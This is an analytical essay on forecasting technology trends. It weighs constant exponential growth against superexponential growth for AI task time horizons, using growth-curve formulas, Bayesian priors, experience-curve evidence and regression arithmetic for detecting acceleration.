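# Exponential or faster? The prior for constant exponential growth in technology trends and the evidence needed to overturn it

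## What exponential and faster-than-exponential growth mean

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps up represent equal multiplications, it appears as a straight line. Many measures of technology come close to this pattern. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) shows on a logarithmic chart that the number has doubled about every two years for more than half a century.

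When the newest points lie above the trend line, a forecaster can respond in three ways. She can keep the old rate and treat the excess as noise or a temporary spurt. She can adopt the newer, steeper rate and extend a new straight line from the present. Or she can treat the acceleration as the trend and extend that, so that each future doubling takes less time than the one before.

AI capabilities pose this problem now. In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that their time horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months (METR, 2026). A system's time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The earlier trend, a doubling every seven months since 2019, would have given a factor of 2.4 over those nine months. A forecaster who extends the series by only three years can get answers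 that differ by a factor of a hundred thousand, depending on which of the three courses she takes.

### Five curves

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises, so doubling times shrink. Infinitely many formulas fit this definition. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a plain exponential and three faster-growing alternatives to six long records of progress in computing, storage and bandwidth. Those four curves and the S-curve are the main candidates for describing a trend that seems to bend.

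| Curve | Formula | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $y = y_0 e^{kt}$ | A straight line |
| Piecewise exponential | $\log y = \alpha + \beta t$ until the breakpoint $\tau$; after it the slope is $\beta + \gamma$ | Two straight stretches that meet at a kink |
| Double exponential | $\log y = \zeta + e^{\eta + \theta t}$ | Bends upward for ever but never becomes vertical |
| Hyperbolic | $y = y_0 (1 - t/t^*)^{-1/B}$, with $B > 0$ | Bends upward and becomes vertical at the date $t^*$ |
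| S-shaped (logistic) | $y = K / (1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)})$ | Nearly straight at first, then bends over and flattens at the ceiling $K$ |

Here $y$ is the quantity, $y_0$ its starting value, $t$ the time and $t_m$ the midpoint of the S-curve. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

Nagy and colleagues found that their four curves were close together within the years the records cover but diverged widely beyond them. Short records have the same problem. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a 2025 essay on a widely read AI forecast, a computational physicist fits two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the early time-horizon data. The difference in fit is negligible, but by 2030 one curve has gone to infinity and the other gives a time horizon of a few months.

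The hyperbola stands apart because it goes to infinity at a finite date, $t^*$, called the finite-time singularity. Its formula divides by zero there and gives meaningless values afterwards. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) plots both the quantity and the time remaining until $t^*$ on logarithmic axes. This makes a hyperbola easy to recognise because it becomes a straight line, but one must choose $t^*$ first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone who works with such models expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality somewhere before $t^*$. It may still describe growth up to that point better than an exponential does. Exponentials have a milder form of the same weakness, since they usually turn out to be the early part of an S-curve.

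Early on, an S-curve is practically indistinguishable from an exponential, and data from that stretch contain almost no information about the height of the ceiling. People still fit S-curves to such data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to the time-horizon series and placed its inflection point, where growth in absolute terms begins to slow, in the past. They meant the fit to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own.

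### One family with one exponent

A single equation links most of these shapes:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

The left side is the growth rate, the increase per unit of time as a share of the current level. The constant $s$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $B$ sets how the growth rate changes as the level rises.

If $B = 0$, the growth rate is $s$ at every level, and growth is exponential. If $B$ is above 0, the growth rate rises with the level, and growth is hyperbolic. If $B$ is below 0, the growth rate falls as the level rises, and the curve bends below a straight line on a logarithmic scale; at $B = -1$, the quantity grows by the same amount each year. Ord writes the same family with an exponent $r = B + 1$, and Nagy and colleagues use a shape parameter $\lambda = -B$.

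Any positive $B$ produces a singularity, however small it is. The date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{B\,g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. So the size of $B$ matters a great deal in practice. A quantity that grows by 10% a year with $B = 0.01$ has its singularity a thousand years off, and for any ordinary planning purpose it is exponential. With $B = 1$ the same quantity has ten years.

With exponent $B$, each doubling takes $2^{-B}$ times as long as the one before. When $B = 1$, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only twice as long as the first.

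A piecewise exponential belongs to the family if $s$ can jump at the breakpoint while $B$ stays at 0. The S-curve falls outside the family because its growth rate drops towards zero as the level nears a ceiling. The double exponential also falls outside it, because its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level instead of a power of the level. Economists' models commonly assume the power form, in which all faster-than-exponential growth has a singularity. Ord shows that this link comes from the assumption. If a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, its growth is faster than exponential, but its level is finite at every future date. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that a singularity is approaching.

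Whether growth counts as exponential or faster also depends on the scale of measurement, so a claim that some capability grows faster than exponentially is always about one particular measure of it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and Ord points out that the same progress is exponential in those odds.

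### When each doubling takes 10% less time

Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the rule by which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, modelled superexponential growth for the AI 2027 scenario. The doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67, and so on. This is a geometric series, and its sum is finite:

$$7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + \dots = \frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

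If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the limit is 40 months. In the growth-rate family, this is a hyperbola with $B \approx 0.15$, since each doubling time is then $2^{-0.15}$, or about 0.9, times the previous one.

That sum does not depend on the starting level. The essay on AI 2027 notes that even starting from a time horizon of a nanosecond would not change the date of the singularity.

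To get the level after $t$ months, one first counts the doublings completed by then. With a first doubling time $T$, the count is

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 - t/(10T)\right)}{\ln 0.9}$$

and the level has multiplied by $2^n$. A constant doubling time gives simply $n = t/T$.

| Rule | Growth after 3 years | Growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 35-fold | 380-fold |
| First doubling 7 months, each later one 10% shorter | 116-fold | 363,000-fold |
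| Every doubling takes 4 months | 512-fold | 33,000-fold |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 3.8 million-fold | No value: the formula reached infinity at month 40 |

If a system's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 7 months, it reaches 380 hours after five years, a little over two months of full-time work. If each doubling instead takes less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 363,000 hours in the same five years, or about 180 working years.

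The two rules that start with a 7-month doubling time diverge slowly at first. After one year they give 3.3-fold and 3.4-fold growth, a 5% difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. They differ by a factor of about three after three years and nearly a thousand after five. For a three-year forecast, it matters more whether the current doubling time is 7 months or 4 than whether it shrinks from a 7-month start. By year five, the shrinking matters more.

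The result is also very sensitive to the 10% figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the singularity moves from month 70 to month 140, and five-year growth falls from 363,000-fold to about 1,900-fold. So a forecaster who extrapolates acceleration needs a good estimate of how fast the doubling time shrinks, which is much harder to estimate from a few data points than the doubling time itself.

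### Prior odds and Bayes factors

How far should a few high points move someone who began by expecting a straight line? Bayesian statistics splits the answer in two. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before one considers the data in question. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule that joins them:

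$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{prior odds}$$

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to shrinking doubling times and 95% to the old constant rate. (The AI researcher Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, treats 5% as about the highest probability to give a superexponential fit to current time-horizon data.) A new measurement then comes in well above the constant-rate trend line. She estimates that shrinking doubling times would produce a point that high 40% of the time and the constant rate 10% of the time. The Bayes factor is therefore 4, the posterior odds are 4 to 19, and her probability for shrinking doubling times rises from 5% to 17%.

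If she had started at 50%, the same point would have taken her to 80%. Two people can agree about the strength of the evidence and still reach very different probabilities if their starting probabilities differ. On the verbal scale that Kass and Raftery proposed, which Navarro and Foxcroft reproduce, a Bayes factor from 3 to 20 is "positive" evidence and one from 20 to 150 is "strong". Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 19 needs a factor of 19, near the top of the "positive" range, just to reach even odds.

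The hypothesis that doubling times shrink doesn't specify how fast they shrink. The probability of the data under it is therefore an average over all the rates the forecaster thought possible beforehand, including those that fit badly, rather than the probability under the best-fitting rate. This averaging corrects for the fact that an extra adjustable number can always bring a curve closer to the points.

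The example so far has left out the possibility that growth has moved to a new constant rate and will stay there. Suppose the forecaster starts with 70% on the old rate, 25% on a lasting new rate and 5% on shrinking doublings, and that the new rate, like shrinking doublings, would produce the high point 40% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives weights in the ratio 7:10:2. The old rate drops from 70% to 37%, while the new constant rate rises to 53% and shrinking doublings to 11%. The high point makes it much more likely that growth is faster than it was, but it doesn't help distinguish a lasting new rate from shrinking doublings, because the odds between those two remain 5 to 1.

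### Faster now, faster still, faster eventually

People who argue about superexponential growth are often defending different claims. Some claim that growth is faster now than it used to be. Others claim that it will keep speeding up, so forecasts should extrapolate the recent acceleration. Still others claim only that growth will speed up eventually, once some cause not yet at work becomes strong enough.

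Hilton accepts that time horizons may well grow faster in the near future than in the near past. He also thinks a superexponential trend is fairly likely at some point, because AI may come to speed up AI research. But he rejects taking the rate at which the trend has steepened and projecting it forward.

A few good recent measurements can settle whether growth is faster now. To conclude that it will keep speeding up, we need either a record long enough to show doubling times falling repeatedly or a cause that we can show is already operating. The claim that growth will eventually speed up rests almost entirely on causal argument. Current data can neither confirm nor refute it, and without a date it doesn't change any number in a three-year forecast.

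Arguments go wrong when they treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. A sixfold rise in nine months is good evidence that the growth rate has increased but, as the three-way example shows, poor evidence that it will keep increasing. Sceptics can make a similar mistake. Showing that the latest jump had a one-off cause weakens the extrapolation but doesn't make later acceleration less likely. Ord gives a mathematical reason for both sides to be cautious. Unless one assumes a particular formula, measurements over a limited range cannot establish whether a process is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how it grows at levels nobody has yet observed.

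"Will go on speeding up" also doesn't have to mean forever. In a path that Ord finds plausible for AI that improves AI, growth runs at one constant rate, speeds up for a while as machines take over the research, and then settles at a second, much higher constant rate before it levels off. A hyperbola could fit the middle stretch very well and still be badly wrong about what follows, so a forecaster who expects the growth rate to keep rising has to say for how long.

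## Why forecasters start from constant exponential growth

In a 2025 post, *Against superexponential fits to current time horizon measurements*, Hilton called it unreasonable to put more than 5% weight on superexponential fits. He recommended instead fitting a straight line on the logarithmic chart, using a period of data as long as the forecast, so that a five-year forecast uses the last five years of data. He thinks it is even better to reduce the weight of older points gradually than to drop them at a cutoff. He wants wide error bars on the slope, because the points are few and noisy and many come from closely related models. But he doubts that the error bars should be wide enough to include the superexponential curve more than a few years out.

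The rule gives a recent speed-up less weight in longer forecasts. Suppose a time horizon doubled every 7 months for years and then every 4 months for the past year. For the next year, the rule repeats the past year's 8-fold growth. For the next five years, it uses the average pace of the past five, a doubling every 6.1 months, or about 930-fold growth. The 4-month pace would give 33,000-fold growth. A forecaster who uses the rule for five years ahead therefore assumes that most of the speed-up will fade.

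One of the AI 2027 forecasters largely agreed with Hilton's reading of the data, replying that the measurements barely distinguish the two curves. The team had given exponential and superexponential growth equal weight for conceptual reasons, mainly the idea that an AI system that has mastered long projects needs few new skills for even longer ones. Hilton gives superexponential growth a probability of at most 5%, compared with the team's 50%, and almost all of that gap comes from their priors.

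### One number fewer

Constant exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which two numbers describe: a level and a slope. A bending curve needs at least one more. The extra number lets the curve fit past data more closely, but its forecasts are often worse.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for the cost of 62 technologies and blamed overfitting for the poor forecasts of two of them. One, from the economist William Nordhaus, let cost depend on both time and the amount produced. It fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. The other, which also had an extra parameter, did poorly at long range. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, add that with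 records this short, fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse.

This is a good reason not to estimate the bend from a handful of points, but a weaker reason to believe that there is no bend. A forecaster could fix the exponent $B$ at 0.15, so that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, as easily as at 0. Either way she would have only a level and a pace to estimate, so she can't choose between the two values by counting parameters.

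The best argument for zero is that constant exponential growth looks the same from every year. A hyperbola has a special date, $t^*$, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes has no grounds for choosing one. This justifies centring the prior on zero, but putting nearly all the probability on exactly zero is a convention, since hardly any real process grows at a perfectly constant rate.

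A prior that is spread around zero gives different results. If a quantity now doubles every 7 months, its singularity falls within ten years only if $B$ is above about 0.084. Under a bell-curve prior for $B$ centred on zero, the chance of that is about 5% if the standard deviation is 0.05 and 20% if it is 0.1. So someone can accept Hilton's 5% without believing that growth is exactly exponential, but the figure depends heavily on the standard deviation, which few forecasters state.

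The two priors also respond differently to data. Suppose $B$ is measured at 0.15 with a standard error of 0.1. With the narrower bell curve, the combined estimate is 0.03, so the forecast curves slightly, with each doubling about 2% shorter than the last and the singularity 28 years away. If the forecaster had instead put a 95% probability on $B$ being exactly zero, her central forecast would stay on the straight line until the evidence was strong enough to outweigh that prior. With enough data, she could also become nearly certain that growth is exactly exponential, a conclusion she could never reach with the bell curve.

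### Exponential inputs give exponential outputs

Constant exponential growth would deserve a higher prior if some common mechanism produced it. In the main candidate, an input grows exponentially and the output depends on a power of that input.

The classic case is the cost of manufactured goods. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed of aeroplanes that each doubling of cumulative production cut the unit cost by a constant fraction. In symbols, with $c$ for cost and $X$ for everything produced so far,

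$$c = aX^{-w}$$

If production grows exponentially, so that $X = X_0e^{gt}$, substitution gives

$$c = aX_0^{-w}e^{-wgt}$$

Cost then falls exponentially at the rate $wg$, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. The rate is constant only because production grows at a constant rate. For example, suppose each doubling of production cuts cost by 20% and production doubles every three years, roughly the pace that Nagy and colleagues reported for solar panels. Cost then falls by about 7% a year. If production began to double every two years, cost would fall by about 11% a year, even though each doubling still cut it by 20%.

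Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost every one of their 62 cases. They also tested Sahal's identity by comparing each technology's measured Wright exponent $w$ with its rate of cost decline divided by its rate of production growth, and the two matched closely. Lafond and colleagues got the same result on 51 products with a different statistical model.

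None of this shows that production causes the improvement, because falling prices also raise demand, which can increase production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Christopher Magee and others in which costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This is some evidence against Wright's explanation, but it supports the exponential default, which seems to hold in some cases without this mechanism.

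For AI, the input is compute. Hilton argues that a system with twice the time horizon should take about twice as much compute to train, because it gets feedback half as often. Exponential growth in compute would then give exponential growth in horizons. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved roughly exponentially, which would raise the growth rate but keep it constant.

The argument draws on *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), a paper Hilton co-wrote on systems that learn from rewards. The noise in the learning signal comes partly from the task itself and partly from uncertainty about which earlier action earned a reward. The second part grows in proportion to the horizon $h$. Training on $c$ times as many samples offsets $c$ times as much noise, so the number of samples needed is a constant plus a multiple of $h$. At long horizons, doubling $h$ therefore roughly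 doubles the number of samples needed.

Hilton and his co-authors tested this on a toy task. They trained a system to recognise handwritten digits and artificially lengthened the delay over which it had to assign credit. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy followed the predicted line closely, though less well for short horizons and for larger models. Each digit was independent of the one before, so the system never had to plan or explore.

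The larger gap is that the experiment and METR's measurements define "horizon" differently. In the experiment, it is how long the learner waits to find out whether an action worked, while in METR's measurements it is how long a human expert takes to complete the task. Hilton later called the assumption that the two are similar "kind of speculative". In 2026 he added that the time human mathematicians need for the problems AI can solve appeared to have grown faster than exponentially. If a careful study confirmed this, he wrote, it would be substantial evidence against his argument.

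Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a similar proportionality differently. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as researchers use more compute for experiments. They also observe that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that the horizon is a power of effective compute and that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

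The model assumes constant growth, so it isn't independent evidence for it. Whitfill and colleagues' check on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, is more useful. Within a family, the algorithms stay fixed while the compute varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, and a single shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The rise levelled off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the result as decisive.

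Under this mechanism, if compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues put those projections into the model, the date at which AI systems have a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. The model leaves out any speed-up from AI doing the research itself, which would bring these dates forward. Without that speed-up, the time horizon keeps growing at a constant rate only as long as compute does.

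### How well straight lines have forecast

The 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues also tested how well the formulas forecast. The records ran for between 10 and 39 years and covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other goods. For every possible year in each record, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data only, forecast the later years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, followed closely by a constant exponential decline, which did somewhat worse at long range.

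They measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of that gap grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecast, so the gap itself grew at an increasing rate. Using data through 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about five in either direction.

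Magee and his colleagues also found exponential improvement over time in 28 technological domains, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017).

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned the exponential default into a forecast with proper error bars. They modelled the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

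Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. To forecast, one starts from the latest value and extends the average rate over the last $m$ years. If $K$ is known, the expected squared error after $\tau$ years is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from accumulated future shocks, which more data cannot reduce. The second comes from misjudging the average rate and grows with the square of the forecast length, so it accounts for most of the error in long forecasts from short records. With five years of data, the typical error is about $1.1K$ one year ahead, $3.2K$ five years ahead and $10K$ twenty years ahead.

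In this model, shocks are permanent. After a series jumps above its trend line, it continues from the new level at the old rate instead of drifting back. A forecaster who sees a few high points can therefore raise all her forecasts without changing the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasting this way was more accurate on average than fitting a fixed line through all the points, especially at short range.

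They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies, and the errors grew with the forecast length much as the formula predicts. But the simple model underestimated the squared errors by about a factor of two, and to match the real ones they had to let each year's shock partly repeat in the next year. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

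The record is limited evidence for Hilton's 5%. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no significant decline over the full record. Nuclear electricity, whose costs rose, was among them. A forecaster halfway through those records would not have known which ones to leave out. More important, constant growth did well against other simple formulas, but neither study tested a superexponential curve. Estimating a figure like 5% would require taking series that had already begun to bend upward and counting how many continued to do so.

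Hilton's rule of matching the length of the data to the length of the forecast means setting $m = \tau$ in the formula, which gives an expected squared error of $2\tau K^2$. Half of that comes from misjudging the rate, however long the forecast. For a forecast one year ahead, one year of data gives $2K^2$, while sixteen years would give $1.06K^2$. Farmer and Lafond tried different windows and found that longer ones worked better, up to sixteen years, the longest that a reasonable number of their records allowed.

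So for ordinary technologies, the rule throws away useful data. It makes sense only if the underlying rate shifts, because older data are then misleading. Farmer and Lafond grant that a shorter window can give better forecasts under that condition. Hilton thinks such a shift has happened in AI, with the arrival of reasoning models. But when he discards the older data, he relies on the rate being unstable, and a prior for constant growth then becomes a prior for a series of constant rates, each lasting for an unknown time.

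### Spurts without a cause worth extrapolating

Hilton also gives an argument that requires no knowledge of any particular trend. A measure such as the time horizon depends on many things, from chip supply to the choice of test tasks, so it will fluctuate for idiosyncratic reasons. He sees no reason why the fluctuations should favour one direction. A steep recent stretch is therefore more likely to be a temporary fluctuation than the start of a lasting acceleration, even if nobody has identified its cause.

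Technology data are mostly consistent with constant exponential growth. Because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next, good years tend to cluster, and a short run of fast progress can look like acceleration even when the long-run rate hasn't changed. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to eleven years. Over longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

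Faster-improving technologies also had noisier records, with a yearly shock $K$ typically about three-quarters of the yearly improvement. A time horizon that doubles every 7 months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, so by this rule of thumb its $K$ would be around 0.9. Over nine months, one standard deviation would then be a factor of about 2.2. METR's sixfold rise was 2.5 times what the old trend would have given, which is a fairly ordinary fluctuation by the standards of technology costs.

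The comparison is rough because a time horizon is not a cost, and its growth is faster than that of anything in the sample. The series has also been smoother than the rule of thumb implies. Ge and colleagues report that METR's straight line had an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A jump stands out more in a smoother series, so this one deserves more weight than the rule of thumb would give it, though it is still only one jump.

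### Straight lines end too

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and some critics of trend extrapolation conclude that forecasters should expect a slowdown by default. Ge and colleagues make this argument about AI, using a model in which overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. They prove that this product grows exponentially until the first component passes its midpoint. Its growth rate then falls as one component after another flattens out, and growth stops after the last one does. In their view, forecasting continued exponential growth means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on schedule.

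Long exponentials do seem to be made up of overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of innovation. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, describes the decades of steady progress in chips this way. We can't tell from this how long new curves will keep appearing. Chipmakers kept finding them for decades, but aircraft designers went from propellers to jets to ramjets, and then the speed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

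The essayist Scott Alexander takes the other side in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), "sigmoid" being another name for the S-curve. He accepts that every exponential ends and denies that this helps anyone say when. His examples are forecasters who kept calling the turn too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. He gives first place to the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which he says missed what happened next. (They had called continued exponential growth plausible as well.)

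Alexander's three cases are too few to give a success rate, and he picked them because they were embarrassing. Broader evidence points the other way. Gardner and McKenzie's *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* tested a method that damps trends, so that each period's forecast growth is a fixed fraction of the previous period's. On 1,001 series, it beat methods that extended a linear trend without damping, most clearly at long range. Gardner later cited a review that called the damped trend a benchmark for all other methods to beat.

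Damping makes a large difference to an exponential forecast. If a quantity doubled twice last year and its growth rate falls by 10% a year, it doubles 7.4 times over the next five years instead of 10, so it grows 165-fold instead of about 1,000-fold. But Gardner and McKenzie used mostly business and economic series, and they compared damping with an undamped linear trend. In data on technology costs, Farmer and Lafond saw only a slight slowing, and only in forecasts of more than a decade. Damping is therefore a reasonable hedge in a three-year technology forecast, though there is little evidence for making it the default.

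Alexander's own default is Lindy's law, the idea that a process one knows nothing about should last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has run for $a$ years has a $t/(t+a)$ chance of ending within the next $t$ years. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote, which gives it a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of ending within the next two years.

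The 22% comes from a formula that sets the median remaining life equal to the age and makes the mean infinite. Lasting as long again "on average" literally means that the mean remaining life equals the age, and on that assumption the chance of an end within two years is $1-(7/9)^2$, or 40%. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that a mean remaining life proportional to age requires lifetimes to follow a power law, in which a few last far longer than the rest, but nobody has shown that the lifetimes of technology trends follow one.

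The physicist Carlton Caves raised a deeper objection in response to J. Richard Gott, who justified a rule of this kind by arguing that we have no reason to think we are observing a thing at a special moment in its life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this principle alone doesn't let us predict how much longer a thing of known age will last. Before we learn its age, we can say there is an even chance that we are seeing it in the first half of its life. Once we know its age, we also need to know how long such things usually last. For example, few people would expect a man of eighty to live another eighty years. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves also objected that Gott's rule treats everything else we could find out about the phenomenon as irrelevant. Alexander partly avoids this objection, because he offers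 Lindy's law only for cases of real ignorance and says that a good model of the process is better.

Even taken at face value, Lindy's law supports the straight line less than it seems to. It estimates when a trend will change, and that change could be a speedup or a slowdown. The estimate also depends on the trend's age, which Alexander counts from the last change. If the pace of AI progress shifted in 2024, the present trend was only about two years old in 2026, and the same formula gives an even chance of another change within two years. The law therefore offers little support for the newer, faster rate, which produces the most striking forecasts.

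### Which record to start from

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI progress will stop short of some alarming level. They should either produce a model of the process or explain why they reject Lindy's law. Hilton in effect puts the burden on anyone who says growth will keep accelerating. Both assume by default that a trend will continue, but what counts as continuing depends on how far back one looks.

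Karnofsky works through this problem for the world economy in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Someone who looks at the past two centuries sees growth of a few per cent a year and will demand strong evidence before believing in anything much faster. But growth mostly accelerated over economic history as a whole, so someone who takes that longer view can regard the recent steady period as the interruption. Karnofsky uses the long view to argue that explosive growth this century doesn't face an overwhelming burden of proof. He doesn't use it as his main forecast, and he says the recent steadiness makes him especially sceptical of dates before 2036.

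The technology records divide in a similar way. The 62 series of 10 to 39 years mostly show constant rates. In the long computing records that Nagy and colleagues studied in 2011, the rates rose. In 2013 they concluded that constant exponential growth is a reasonable approximation only over short spans. Farmer and Lafond suggest a limit of about fifty years.

For a forecast of three to five years, the short records are the closer match, and they support Hilton's position. The gentle acceleration seen over a century would hardly show in five years. But the disputed AI curves accelerate far more sharply, with singularities a few years away, and neither set of records contains many precedents for them. The long records can support a prior centred on slight acceleration, but not a 50% chance that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last. Starting from that assumption requires a causal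 argument specific to AI.

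## How much data it takes to detect acceleration

A forecaster who starts at 5% and has no causal argument for acceleration must rely on the data to change her mind. A standard regression shows how much data she needs. She puts performance on a logarithmic scale, so that $y$ counts doublings, and fits a straight line plus a curvature term:

$$y = a + bt + ct^2 + \text{noise}$$

The growth rate at time $t$ is $b + 2ct$ doublings a year. If $c$ is zero, growth is exponential. If $c$ is positive, the growth rate rises by $2cT$ over a record of $T$ years. Suppose she has $n$ measurements at even intervals, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of $c$, the typical size of the error in her estimate, is then about

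$$\frac{13.4\,\sigma}{T^2\sqrt{n}}$$

The 13.4 is $\sqrt{180}$. A straight line can fit much of a $t^2$ curve, so she can estimate $c$ only from the remainder. When the dates are evenly spread, that remainder has a variance of $T^4/180$.

The length of the record matters far more than the number of points. Extra points average out the noise, but it takes four times as many to halve the standard error of the estimated acceleration. A longer record makes the bend larger. A curve that departs from a straight line by half a doubling over three years departs by two doublings over six, while the noise on each point stays the same. Doubling the record's length therefore helps as much as having sixteen times as many points. In practice, a record twice as long also has about twice as many points, so the standard error falls by a factor of about 5.7.

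Particle physicists use the same formula to measure how sharply a magnetic field bends a particle's track. *Position detectors & Tracking* (Österberg, 2025) gives R. L. Gluckstern's 1963 version, which replaces $n$ with $n+4$ and is more accurate for small samples. With 14 points, it makes the standard error 12% smaller.

### Fourteen points over six years

Take $n = 14$, $T = 6$ years, an average doubling time of 7 months, and $\sigma = 0.7$ doublings, so that a typical point is off the trend by a factor of 1.6. The standard error of $c$ is

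$$\frac{13.4 \times 0.7}{36 \times 3.74} \approx 0.070$$

The change in the growth rate over the whole record, $2cT$, then has a standard error of 0.84 doublings a year. That is about half the average growth rate of 1.71 doublings a year, so the estimate is imprecise.

Even odds from a 5% prior take a Bayes factor of 19, as before, and 90% takes nine times that, or 171. The BIC turns these into standard errors. It charges $\ln n$ for each extra parameter, so if the estimated curvature is $z$ standard errors above zero, adding it improves the score by $z^2 - \ln n$. The Bayes factor is approximately $e^{(z^2 - \ln n)/2}$, which gives

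$$z^2 = 2\ln(\text{Bayes factor}) + \ln n$$

For a factor of 19, $z^2$ is $5.9 + 2.6 = 8.5$, so the curvature must be 2.9 standard errors above zero. For a factor of 171, it must be 3.6 standard errors above zero. At 2.9 standard errors, the growth rate rises from 0.5 to 2.9 doublings a year within the six years, so the doubling time falls from about 24 months to about 4.

| Prior | Target | Bayes factor | Standard errors | Doubling time, start to end of 6 years | The same over 3 years |
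|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 19 | 2.9 | 24 to 4.1 months | Shrinking at first, 2.9 months at the end |
| 5% | 90% | 171 | 3.6 | 57 to 3.7 months | Shrinking at first, 2.5 months at the end |
| 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 14 to 4.6 months | Flat at first, 3.5 months at the end |
| 30% | 90% | 21 | 3.0 | 25 to 4.1 months | Shrinking at first, 2.9 months at the end |

The last column has the same 14 points spread over only three years. To raise a 5% prior for acceleration to even odds, performance would have to start out halving about every 16 months. With a 30% prior, it would still have to start out flat. At this noise level, three years of data can't bring either prior to even odds if performance was growing throughout.

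Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time-horizon series in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their first data covered only models from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three months. They concluded that extrapolating from such a short record would not be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the series back to 2019.

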